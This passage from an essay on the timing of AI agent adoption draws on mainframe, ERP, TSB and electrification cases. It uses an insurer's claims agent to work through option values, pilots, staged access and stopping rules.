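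Bresnahan and Greenstein's *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996) followed 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989. By the end of 1994, between 42% and 60% had started to install servers, depending on which machines count as servers, but only 15% had removed their last mainframe. Some sites left the survey early, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

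The most complicated sites were slow to move off mainframes, although the trade press had expected them to go first because their users were the most unhappy. People blamed the delay on dependence on suppliers such as IBM, or on computer departments that protected their own jobs. In a related working paper, Bresnahan and Greenstein call the most popular theories "far wrong".

Bresnahan and Greenstein tested the theories using the software at each site. At sites that ran complex shared databases, the wait before the first server was about 10% to 15% longer if the share of software written in-house was one standard deviation higher. At sites with simple software, the difference was under 3% and not statistically significant. But in-house software did not delay the removal of the last mainframe. If computer departments had been obstructing the change, they would probably have delayed that step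 too. Bresnahan and Greenstein therefore lean towards the explanation that these sites first had to work out how to rebuild programs nobody else had.

They call this work by users "co-invention". Waiting made only part of it easier. Between 1989 and 1994, suppliers produced better programming tools, standards became more stable, and more programmers learned the new systems, so a site that waited benefited from all three without paying to develop them. But no supplier could redesign the site's own jobs and procedures. An insurer that waits will find better agents and connectors on sale next year, but it will still have to write down what "see note" means in its claim files.

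Many sites also ran the old and new systems side by side until they trusted the new one, so that they could switch back if needed. This could mean paying for duplicate equipment and software, at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, for many months. Among the moves from mainframe to server that the researchers could identify, the share with such an overlap rose from 23% in 1988–90 to 50% in 1992–94. One possible explanation is that the sites with the most to lose moved later, though the figures alone don't prove it. The insurer could similarly keep its handlers for a time, but it would give up much of the $15 saving on each claim.

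Sites also expanded their mainframes more slowly before shutting them down. They put new programs on servers and left established ones on the mainframe, so total mainframe capacity kept growing even as servers spread.

Bresnahan and Greenstein recorded when sites moved but not what each site gained or lost by its timing, so their data don't prove that waiting was profitable.

### One system for the whole company

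Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software replaces a company's separate programs for finance, stock, orders and staff with one system. When a salesperson enters an order, the software can adjust the production plan and create the invoice. A mistake in the order can carry into both, which makes ERP a useful comparison for agents in core systems.

Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, put the typical cost of an ERP project at about $15 million. About 60% went on setting up, installing and customising the software rather than buying it. On average, installation took 21 months and benefits began after 31 months.

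If the insurer's agent took 31 months to produce benefits, only 29 of its 60 months would remain. At the expected $1 million a year, the benefits would total $2.4 million before discounting, less than the $3 million cost. Waiting a year wouldn't make the project worthwhile, because even a good agent would then produce only 17 months of benefits, worth $2.8 million. An insurer with a fixed end date should therefore find out how long integration takes before considering the option value of waiting.

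Hitt and colleagues matched SAP's American sales records from 1986 to 1998 with companies' accounts to see whether ERP paid off. SAP was the largest supplier, and about 350 of the companies had bought its software. Adopters were 1.7% to 4.2% more productive than other firms, depending on the method. But better companies may have been more likely to buy ERP, so the next table compares adopters with themselves at different stages.

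| Measure | Change during installation | Further change after completion |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, based on value added | +3.6% | −4.7% |
| Productivity, based on total output | +2.4% | −1.7% |
| Stock market value, relative to assets | +6.3% | +1.6% |

The productivity gains came during installation and mostly disappeared afterwards. Hitt and colleagues suggest that parts of the system were working before the project ended, and that firms tightened their stock control at the same time. The later fall may reflect maintenance costs or a loss of flexibility. None of the changes in the table is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the data contain few observations after completion, so they are weak evidence about the long run.

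Investors seem to have expected lasting benefits. Market value rose 7.9% in total, with about four-fifths of the increase coming during installation. Hitt and colleagues interpreted the remaining fifth as a discount for the risk that an unfinished project might fail.

Firms that used the software's manufacturing, finance, computing and personnel modules did slightly better than firms that also added project management. For an insurer, this is a reason to value each further connection separately, since an agent with access to everything may not be worth the most.

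The study compares adopters with non-adopters rather than early adopters with late ones. It suggests that a large, disruptive system can be worth having on average, but it doesn't show when to buy one.

### Cost overruns and a failed weekend

An average can hide the projects that go badly wrong. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011) and found an average cost overrun of 27%. But one project in six cost, on average, three times its budget, a 200% overrun. The other five-sixths must then have come in about 8% under budget on average.

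Flyvbjerg and colleagues later studied 5,392 projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) and found that overruns follow a power law. Extreme overruns are therefore far more common than they would be under a bell curve, and a few projects can account for much of the total. The researchers suggest that this happens because components are connected, so a fault in one part forces changes in the next. An agent linked to claims, payments and customer records has many such connections.

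A 27% overrun would raise the insurer's integration cost from $3 million to $3.81 million. Committing now would be worth slightly less than zero instead of $0.79 million. Waiting would be worth $1.15 million instead of $1.52 million, a smaller drop because an insurer that waits pays for integration only if the agent is good. The option value of waiting would therefore rise from $0.73 million to about $1.17 million. Many of the projects in the 2011 study were far larger than the insurer's, so 27% may be too pessimistic. Still, the budget a board sees is probably optimistic.

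TSB, a British bank, had one of the costliest failures. Over a weekend in April 2018, it moved about 5.2 million customers from a system run by its former owner, Lloyds, to one built by a subsidiary of its new owner, Sabadell. The data arrived largely intact, but the new system did not work properly. Up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts at some point, and TSB did not return to normal until December.

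The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022 for failing to organise and control the migration properly or manage the risks of relying on its supplier. By then the bank had paid customers £32.7 million in compensation. An independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May had already found that neither the system nor the supplier was ready. The review criticised the decisions to move almost everyone at once and to plan backwards from the desired date. It also found that the supplier had run some crucial tests on only one of the system's two data centres.

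TSB had planned to move in November 2017 but postponed by about five months. The delay had little value because the bank didn't use it to find out whether both data centres could handle the load. The insurer would make the same mistake if it postponed its agent for a year without testing any models on old claims.

About 80,000 customers, or 1.5%, left TSB in 2018. If the insurer lost 1.5% of its two million customers for four years, the loss would be worth about $3.5 million today, more than the cost of integration. Waiting would be a mistake if only 0.6% left for a rival with a good agent, so either choice could lose the insurer customers. But customers leave within weeks of a failed launch, whereas they move gradually to a rival with faster claims, which gives the insurer time to notice.

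### The early dip in productivity

Even successful projects can look like failures at first, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major technology has to train people, redesign processes and reorganise data. Its accounts record the cost of this work at once but don't record the new skills and processes as assets.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million of output a year, then assigns ten of them to redesign the work. Output falls to $9 million, so the firm looks 10% less productive even though it is building something valuable. If output later rises to $11 million, the firm looks 10% more productive than at the start, but part of that increase is the return on the redesign. A graph of measured productivity dips and then rises, like a J.

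The early dip in productivity is therefore partly a measurement error. After counting hidden investment linked to computers and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that American productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. But productivity also dips at firms that adopt a technology badly, and it may never recover.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, looks for the J-curve in census data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. In a simple comparison, AI adoption lowered short-run productivity by 1.3 percentage points. Correcting for which firms choose to adopt AI raised the estimated loss to about 60 points. The estimates differ so much that the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Older businesses lost the most, and about a third of their loss came from abandoning established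 ways of managing production. Among businesses that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster.

The dip makes other firms' results less reliable evidence for the insurer. Suppose another insurer's first-year results look bad for every bad agent, and also for 40% of good agents because the staff are still adapting. If the insurer sees good results, it connects its own agent. If it sees bad results, the chance that the agent is good is only 29%, so it doesn't connect and sometimes misses a good investment. This reduces the value of waiting from $1.52 million to $0.91 million, and its advantage over committing now from $0.73 million to $0.12 million. If good agents looked bad more than about 48% of the time, committing now would be the better choice.

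An insurer that is waiting can learn more by asking an early adopter about its costly errors than about its first-year profit. Retraining claims handlers lowers first-year profit whether or not the agent pays the right claims.

Factory electrification took even longer to pay off. According to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors provided less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, almost two decades after the first public power stations opened. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came in the 1920s, once factories had a motor on each machine and could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

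Firms with good steam equipment had reason to keep using it, while firms building new factories could design them around electric motors. The insurer could similarly redesign its process when it replaces its claims system in year five.

### What separated the cases

| Case | What was uncertain | What waiting revealed or brought | What was sunk | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debit cards in shops | Demand from shops and customers | The growth of the market | The cost of entry | A network that waited about three years, on a later reconstruction |
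| Cash machines | Whether customers would use them | That they did, too late to gain market share | Machines and supporting systems | The earliest adopters |
| Client/server | Whether it could handle complex work | Better tools, stable standards, trained programmers | Rewritten programs and retraining | Not measured |
| ERP | Cost, disruption and fit | Not studied | Set-up and customisation | Adopters on average, though cause and effect are unclear |
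| TSB's migration | Whether the new system could carry all customers | Little, because the tests had gaps | The new system and the harm to customers | Rival banks |
| Factory electricity | How to design a factory around motors | Better layouts | Steam engines, shafts and buildings | Firms able to redesign |

Waiting helped when others were doing work the waiting firm could use, such as building a market or writing better tools. It did the most harm when the first firms could win customers who then stayed. The claims agent looks more like client/server on both counts, since other firms are improving the tools and few policyholders will switch insurers over how claims are processed. An agent that sells insurance directly to customers could be more like the cash machine.

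### Where agents are different

AI improves much faster than these technologies did. A bank that installed a cash machine in 1974 bought a product similar to the one available in 1971. If the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score keeps falling 13-fold a year, it will be roughly 2,200 times lower after three years. A late adopter of agents may therefore start with something far better than the pioneer bought, so the pioneer is less likely to keep its lead for long unless it can upgrade easily.

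Electric motors worked long before factories knew how to use them, and client/server tools improved years before most sites gave up their mainframes. Slow technical progress was not the main cause of these delays, so an insurer should be sceptical of any plan that assumes integration will speed up as fast as the models improve.

Agents also need retesting whenever the model changes. A site that ran client/server and mainframe systems side by side could stop doing so once the results matched, so it paid for the comparison once per system. An insurer that uses an agent has to keep paying for tests.

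AI agents, however, are much cheaper to try than these earlier technologies were. Yankee 24 could not find out in 1987 how New Englanders would shop in 1990, and a factory owner couldn't test a new layout without moving machines. The insurer can run an agent on 2,000 old claims at 50 cents each, or about $1,000, plus the handlers' time to check the results. The trial won't answer every question, but it lets the insurer learn something before committing $3 million. An organisation can therefore learn more at less risk than the older cases suggest.

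### Stories that nobody tells

People who argue about timing tend to pick famous cases, which overrepresent successes. Dos Santos and Peffers could study cash machines for more than a decade because cash machines succeeded. Consultants who urge banks to be first rarely mention Pronto, an early home banking service for personal computers that Chemical Bank in New York launched in 1983 and closed in 1989.

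Suppose pioneers gain $5 million each on four technologies that succeed and lose $4 million each on six that fail. A researcher who studies only the successes would find that moving first earns $5 million, although pioneers lose an average of $0.4 million across all ten. A board considering cash machines in 1971 could not know whether they would succeed.

Successful delays are just as easy to miss. Yankee 24 became an example because the market it waited for arrived. A firm that never bought a technology that later failed has nothing to announce, and a firm that waited too long may have closed or merged before anyone could ask it. The Spanish data begin in 1988, so they omit any savings bank that disappeared between 1981 and 1988, including any that spent too much on machines. The finding that early AI adopters in American manufacturing grew faster likewise excludes adopters that went out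 of business.

Evidence from failures has the opposite bias. TSB's customers, regulators and lawyers produced a detailed public record of what went wrong, while a bank that moves its accounts without trouble leaves almost no record. Someone who had read only about TSB would greatly overestimate the chance of disaster. Flyvbjerg's samples are better because they include ordinary projects, though only from organisations that kept records and agreed to share them.

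The insurer can build a fairer sample from its own history. It can list every large system project it approved in the past ten years, including those it cancelled or never finished, and compare each project's planned cost and date with what happened. It should also include the projects it postponed and check whether anyone learned anything during the delay. Ten projects would be too few to give precise odds, but if six of them ran a year late, the board would have good reason to doubt a plan in which the claims agent starts earning in its first year.

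## Running a pilot and setting the conditions for commitment

An insurer can learn a good deal about an agent from old claims and from other firms, but only using the agent will show how it performs when the insurer's claims system is slow, what claims handlers do with the cases it passes on, and which brokers send paperwork that it misreads. A pilot provides this information for much less than the $3 million cost of full integration.

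### What a pilot is worth

In the main example, waiting a year is worth $1.52 million if the year reveals the agent's error rate and $0.15 million if it doesn't. Suppose the insurer sees only a 30% chance that outside news will reveal the rate. Waiting is then worth

0.3 × $1.52 million + 0.7 × $0.15 million = $0.56 million.

Committing now is worth $0.79 million, so an insurer with only these two choices should commit.

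Suppose the insurer can also run a one-year pilot that costs $0.3 million and reveals the agent's error rate. At the end of the year, the insurer connects the agent only if the rate is 0.25%, just as it would if it had waited and learned the rate from outside. That choice is worth $1.52 million today, or $1.22 million after subtracting the cost of the pilot.

| Choice | Error rate 0.25% | Error rate 0.75% | Average |
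|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | $4.58 million | −$3.00 million | $0.79 million |
| Wait a year, with a 30% chance of news | $3.04 million | −$1.91 million | $0.56 million |
| Pilot for a year | $2.74 million | −$0.30 million | $1.22 million |

The pilot would remain the best choice at any cost up to $0.73 million. Waiting would be better only if the chance of outside news were above 78%, because the insurer would then be paying for information it could probably get free.

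A real pilot may not reveal the error rate. Without outside news, a $0.3 million pilot needs at least a 69% chance of revealing it to be better than committing now. Time matters even more. If the pilot takes two years instead of one, it is worth only $0.52 million, even if the second year costs nothing extra, so the insurer would do better to commit at the start.

### Upgrade capture and the case for piloting early

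The insurer's pilot is valuable because it reveals whether the agent is good. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, by Gaurav Tewari, compares the same three choices, but in its model a pilot is valuable for the skills it builds. A firm's surplus from AI in each period is A × k × m, where A is the importance of the work, k is the firm's own capability (such as usable data, trained staff and good tests), and m is the quality of the best available AI. That quality is m₀ today and M next period, where M is not yet known and has an average of μ.

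A firm that deploys now pays a sunk cost I, earns today's surplus and gains extra capability d from experience. Its installed system gets only a share ρ of any improvement in AI, which is its upgrade capture. If δ is the discount factor, deploying is worth

A·k₀·m₀ − I + δ·A·(k₀ + d)·[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)].

A firm that waits sees next period's AI and deploys only if that is profitable, so waiting is worth

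δ × the average of max(A·k₀·M − I, 0).

A pilot costs p and adds ℓ to the firm's capability before it makes the same choice:

−p + δ × the average of max(A·(k₀ + ℓ)·M − I, 0).

Faster progress makes all three more valuable, but not equally. It raises the value of waiting more than the value of deploying if

k₀ × (the chance that a waiting firm later deploys) > ρ × (k₀ + d).

In the paper's example, k₀ is 0.8 and d is 0.2. If upgrade capture is 0.2, faster progress favours waiting as long as the waiting firm has more than a 25% chance of deploying later. If upgrade capture is 0.8, faster progress never favours waiting, because that chance would have to exceed 100%.

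The next table gives the paper's results in the model's own units, in which deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12.

| Expected AI quality next period (today = 1) | Upgrade capture | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
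| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

At an expected quality of 1.8, raising upgrade capture from 0.2 to 0.8 switches the best choice from pilot to deploy, with the switch at about 0.48. At an expected quality of 2.4, the switch comes at about 0.73, so a firm that expects very fast progress should commit early only to a system that is very easy to upgrade.

Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from any company's data. He works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and discloses that the firm may hold investments affected by the subject. The model treats rivalry only as a fixed cost of not deploying, so it can't represent a race in which each firm reacts to the other. It also assumes that upgrade capture is free and that a firm always learns a known amount from a pilot.

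Skills gained in the pilot can still add a lot to its value. Suppose the insurer learns enough to save another $1 on each claim in years two to five. That adds $0.29 million to the pilot's value today, nearly as much as the pilot costs. But the insurer benefits only if the lessons still apply to the agent it eventually connects. It could reuse written rules for water damage claims with a different agent, but not a prompt full of corrections for one model's recurring errors.

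### What makes a pilot informative

The insurer should choose the pilot's claims at random from incoming claims, including those with missing documents or angry brokers. The agent should work in the live claims system at busy times, alongside ordinary handlers rather than volunteers who like new software. It can enter each payment for a handler to approve. The insurer can then measure the error rate from the payments as first entered, before any correction, while avoiding most of the losses.

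A pilot also needs a comparison group of claims that handlers settle in the usual way, and auditors who don't know which group each claim belongs to. The calculation so far includes the cost of all the agent's mistakes but none of the handlers'. If handlers make costly errors on 0.2% of claims, replacing the handlers avoids $0.8 million of losses a year. Even an agent with an error rate of 0.75% would then just about recover its $3 million.

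Many firms can't make this comparison. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 56% of IT professionals can't measure the quality of their agents' output. The insurer needs a log, kept outside the agent, that records each action, the amount involved, the model version and who approved the action. Because complaints reveal only some errors, auditors should then check a random sample of logged actions and record the cause of every error they find.

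The tests should also remain usable if the insurer changes models. Checking whether the customer received the right amount will work for any model, but checking whether the agent opened the policy before the repair estimate may fail a better model that works in a different order. The insurer can add each error from the pilot to the tests, with the correct answer and the reason for it.

If the supplier releases a new model during the pilot, the insurer can keep the old one until the pilot ends, or switch to the new one and restart the count. Combining the two models' results would give an error rate that describes neither model.

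### What successful adopters did

Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026), in *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, studied 51 AI deployments at 41 organisations, interviewing executives and project leaders and collecting documents where they could. Organisations deliberately started small in 73% of the cases and presented their pilots as experiments in 63%. When asked what was hardest, people named change management, data quality or process redesign 77% of the time. A pilot that tests only the model would therefore miss most of what these organisations found difficult.

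One of them, a logistics company, receives more than 100,000 invoices a year from repair shops, some by fax or telephone. Before the AI could help, the company had to clear out hundreds of repetitive invoice templates. Its experts then reviewed thousands of the system's outputs on top of their normal work and explained every mistake. The system went live in eight weeks, cut the team from seven people to two, and reached 85% accuracy. The company's president was content with 80%, but an insurer that loses $2,000 on each costly error can't adopt that standard, so it has reason to base its pass mark on its own losses.

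In 61% of the cases, the organisation had an earlier AI failure. Pereira and colleagues selected only deployments that had succeeded, a bias they acknowledge, so this figure doesn't show that a failed pilot is a step towards success. Suppose 1,000 firms try AI, 40 succeed at once, and 60 of the other 960 succeed later. Then 60% of the successful firms have failed before, but a firm that fails at first has only about a 6% chance of succeeding later.

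The study also covers all kinds of AI, and only about ten of its cases involved agents acting on their own. It gives two different periods for its interviews, one ending in January 2025 and the other in February 2026, so some of the systems may have been much weaker than today's.

More recent accounts also support starting narrowly. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, reports that the software company Salesforce went from hundreds of internal agents to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan looked for high-volume work that took a lot of manual effort, such as invoicing, where the price depends on the by-products in each load. It used agents on about $500 million of invoices for one product line over six months, reported significant savings, and now plans to extend them to other lines.

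Freeport's trial on a single product line is a good model for an insurer, which could start with claims for broken windscreens. But Fortune chose these companies from the top of its own ranking for agents, and Salesforce sells the same kind of agents it uses. Lazzaro gives no error rates, so an insurer can't use Freeport's results to estimate its own error rate.

### Raising access one level at a time

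An insurer that moves through the four levels of access in order can stop at any of them. Each step needs a test for going up, a test for going back down, and one named person who decides. The thresholds below are invented, and each insurer would need to set its own.

| Level of access | Test before starting | Result that sends the agent back | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | A review finds that the agent can open only the files it needs | The log shows that it opened other records | Head of information security |
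| Propose a change | No more than 5 costly errors in 2,000 old claims | Handlers have to correct more than 1 draft in 20 | Head of claims |
| Change after approval | Handlers catch at least 45 of 50 wrong payments planted among the drafts | They catch fewer than 40 when the insurer repeats the test | Chief operating officer |
| Change alone, for one type of claim and up to $5,000 | No more than 14 costly errors in 4,000 live claims | 7 or more costly errors in a monthly audit of 1,000 claims | Chief risk officer |

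The planted payments test the handlers rather than the agent, because the handlers' approval is useful only if they still read what they approve. The insurer has to block these payments from going out.

The monthly audit would send back an agent with a 0.25% error rate by chance only about once in six years. It would catch an agent with a 0.75% error rate within two months about 86% of the time. The audit has to continue after commitment because new models and new kinds of fraud can raise the error rate.

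Reducing the agent's access should be easier than expanding it. A shift supervisor who sees strange payments at 6pm on a Friday should be able to return the agent to read-only access immediately, but only the named person should be able to restore its powers. The insurer should keep enough handlers to take over the agent's work until it has worked alone for several months.

In the cases Pereira and colleagues studied, the median productivity gain was 71% where AI handled at least 80% of the work alone and people reviewed exceptions, but 30% where people approved every output. This seems to favour giving agents a high level of autonomy from the start. However, the researchers warn that the difference partly reflects the tasks, because organisations gave AI more freedom where volumes were high and mistakes were recoverable. An insurer that removed approval from disputed injury claims shouldn't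 expect the same gain.

Other firms also restrict agents by type of work. Fortune (2025) describes a survey of 603 business and technology leaders in which 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work. The software company Workato and Amazon's cloud business, which both sell tools for building agents, sponsored the survey.

### Whether firms are becoming more cautious

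In three monthly surveys in 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked whether firms let agents make some changes to live software based on automated tests alone, with no human check, or were working towards it. Plumb reports that the share doing either fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026) gives June's results, and Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026) gives July's sample size.

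| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow or plan changes on automated tests alone | 66% | 75% | 56% |
| Had an agent or AI feature pass tests and then fail customers | 50% | 49% | 61% |

The samples are only partly comparable, because each month a different group of readers and panel members chose to take part. In August, 53% of respondents made the final decision on buying AI, up from 44% in July. That change can't explain the fall in willingness to drop the human check. Decision-makers were more willing than other respondents to drop it in both months, so having more of them should have raised August's figure. Among decision-makers alone, the share willing to drop it fell from 88% to 61%.

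If the samples were random, the drop from July to August would be too large to explain by chance, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 31 points. The drop from June to August is only 10 points, and its interval includes zero. July's figure may therefore have been unusually high, and the drop that followed may not be the start of a decline. The August figure leaves out firms that have no autonomous agents. Including them lowers it to 47%, and it isn't clear which firms June's 66% covers.

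August's 61% covers only firms that test agents before release, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures either. But in all three months, about half or more of the respondents had seen an agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail customers. Passing tests on old claims is therefore enough reason for an insurer to begin a live pilot, but not to let the agent pay claims.

Survey answers also depend on what is asked. *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports a survey by the technology company Caylent in which 98% of business leaders said they would let agents make live changes on their own under certain conditions. Because those conditions include approval gates, audit logs and the ability to reverse a change, many of these leaders could also have told VentureBeat that they were keeping human review.

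Stated conditions are worth little if nobody enforces them. The software company Harness found that 74% of organisations were confident their tests would catch a failure that affected live systems, but only 19% had a gate that automatically blocked every bad release.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance mostly supports staged access, though it doesn't set an acceptable error rate. In an August 2025 opinion, EIOPA, the European insurance regulator, asked insurers to match their controls to the risk of each use of AI, keep records and provide human oversight. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for banks and other financial firms that explicitly cover AI agents. Controls would depend on a system's possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. By that standard, an agent that pays claims needs stronger controls than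 one that summarises them, even if both use the same model.

Guidance for critical infrastructure is stricter because a mistake can injure people. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries issued principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes such as a water plant's pumps. The agencies advise operators to ask first whether AI is the right tool, to keep people responsible for safety, and to make sure the plant can run safely if the AI fails. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. A plant operator may therefore have to stay at the second or third level of access permanently, even if its pilot goes well.

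NIST, the American standards agency, warns that measurements from controlled tests may not carry over to real use, according to *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*. It recommends field tests, monitoring after launch and a clear process for escalating failures. An insurer can follow all of this guidance and still lose money on its agent, so it also needs its own pass mark.

### Whether a pilot is really an option

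The pilot's $1.22 million value depends on the insurer stopping if the agent is bad. Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that firms often don't stop. They conclude that without a firm rule for abandoning a project, a series of investments isn't a real option and its calculated value may be badly misleading.

The insurer's pilot has a 50% chance of a bad result. If the insurer goes ahead anyway, it loses $3 million one year from now, which is equivalent to $2.73 million today. If managers are more than 31% likely to ignore a bad result, the pilot is worth less than committing immediately. If they are certain to ignore it, the pilot only adds cost and delay.

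A share option has a price set by the market and an expiry date set by the contract, but a firm's own project has neither. Nobody can prove that a technology will never work, since it might succeed with more time, more money or a different market. The people running the project also have careers that depend on it, and may see more promise in it than executives with ten other projects to choose from. Managers at one high-technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about "death row", a group of projects that the firm had formally marked for termination but that kept surviving.

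This problem is especially bad for agents because a team whose agent has just failed can always ask to wait for the next model, and waiting will sometimes be the right decision.

Adner and Levinthal recommend setting, before a project begins, strict deadlines, milestones and limits on what it may try. They accept that a firm may then abandon something useful it discovered by accident. Suppose the insurer's agent is poor at settling claims but very good at spotting missing documents. A team that must stop if the agent fails at settling claims might never develop that second use.

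In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow reply that a rule fixed at the start reflects only what the firm knew then. A pilot is meant to teach the firm something, possibly that its original criteria were wrong. They also argue that besides stopping a project, a firm can shrink it, redesign it or use it for something else. One team they describe planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services for public places. After McGrath advised the team to work in stages, it looked for small customers who would pay to solve an existing problem. The company later shut the venture down and moved the work into an existing business, having spent much less than it first planned.

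That is one story from an adviser who took part in it, but their list of other ways to end projects is useful. It includes publishing a spending limit, making costs visible, making failure less threatening, having someone other than the project's founder evaluate it, and changing the project's champion. The last suggestion seems to conflict with Pereira and colleagues, who found that the same executive had sponsored both the failed and the successful attempt in every case they could check. But their sample includes only projects that eventually succeeded, so it leaves out sponsors who kept going with a project that never worked. The insurer can keep its sponsor, and what that person has learned, while letting someone else decide whether to stop.

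A further reply, *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), argues that firms keep funding failing projects mainly outside the unregulated, profit-seeking sector. Banks and insurers are heavily regulated, so this argument offers them little reassurance. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal answered that their critics had treated a strategic trade-off as a simple implementation problem.

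An insurer piloting a claims agent loses little by setting a strict rule, because it only needs to learn whether the agent's error rate is low enough. A firm that just wants to see what agents can do can't write such a rule. It would do better to treat the work as research with a fixed budget and not use option value to justify it.

### A stopping rule with one extension

Even a narrow pilot can end without a clear answer. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes "rational escalation" when there are sunk costs, and the insurer's numbers show how it can happen.

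If the first year's pilot gives no answer, committing without one is then worth $0.17 million, because only four years remain. A second $0.3 million pilot that is certain to give an answer is worth $0.60 million, so the insurer should run it. At the start, however, a plan to run two pilots in a row is worth only $0.24 million, compared with $0.79 million for committing at once. An insurer can therefore make a sensible decision each year and still end up with a bad result.

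If the second pilot is also inconclusive, the insurer should stop. A third pilot would be worth less than it costs, even if it were certain to succeed, because an agent connected after year three would have only two years to run.

Banning every extension would sometimes cost the insurer $0.43 million, the difference between $0.60 million and $0.17 million, but allowing any extension risks a pilot that never ends. A reasonable compromise is to allow one extension, and only if the team can explain why they will learn something in the second year that they didn't in the first. The second pilot is worth running only if it has at least a 52% chance of giving an answer. The team has good reason to expect an answer if the log now records the model version, which it didn't before, but not if they just need more time.

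The insurer should write the rule before it sees any results. The rule should name the end date, the spending limit, the pass mark and the person who decides, and define a costly error precisely enough that two auditors would usually agree on what counts as one. The insurer also needs a rule for new models. It could require each one to pass the test on old claims first and then compete for funding as a new pilot, so that a new release doesn't automatically prolong the current pilot.

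The conditions for going ahead have to be just as firm. With four years left, the insurer can recover the $3 million only if the agent's error rate is below 0.51%. A pass mark of 14 errors in 4,000 claims, or 0.35%, leaves a margin for chance in the pilot's results. If the agent passes, the insurer should commit promptly, because another year of checking would cost it more than $1 million in gains from an agent it already believes is good.

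### How the decision goes wrong

An endless pilot is easy to recognise from its paperwork. The end date has moved more than once, or someone changed the pass mark after seeing the results. The firm may also be starting new pilots every quarter without ending any. The technology services company Kyndryl spent its first year counting agents, but its chief information officer told Lazzaro that the count "wasn't telling me the true story". A board that is told the number of pilots should ask how many have led to a decision.

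Demonstrations on easy cases show a very low error rate and few surprises. Suppose 70% of claims are simple, and the agent makes costly errors on 0.1% of those and 1.9% of the rest. A demonstration that uses only simple claims will show an error rate of 0.1%, but the rate across all claims is 0.64%, which is too high for the company to recover the cost of integration. It is a warning sign if the supplier or the project team chose the claims for the demonstration.

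Using the agent only for simple claims may still be worthwhile. This gains $1.82 million a year, compared with only $0.44 million if the agent settles every claim, because losses on complicated claims offset most of the savings. It is a mistake to test the agent on one kind of claim and then commit to using it for all of them.

A deadline has been copied from a rival if nobody can explain the launch date without mentioning a competitor, a conference or a supplier's discount. Managers then shorten the tests to fit the date, much as TSB planned its migration backwards from a target date. The rival may also have done less than its announcement suggests, since "agents in claims" could mean an agent that only summarises files. Before changing its own date, the insurer should find out how much access the rival's agent has and how many claims it settles.

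Waiting can look prudent even when the insurer hasn't decided what it needs to find out. ITPro's *Is enterprise agentic AI adoption matching the hype?* cites a poll by the research company Gartner in which 31% of respondents planned to wait for the technology to develop before investing further. Waiting is reasonable if they have decided what to measure and when to reconsider. If two successive reviews contain the same sentence about monitoring developments and no new figures, the insurer is probably learning nothing.
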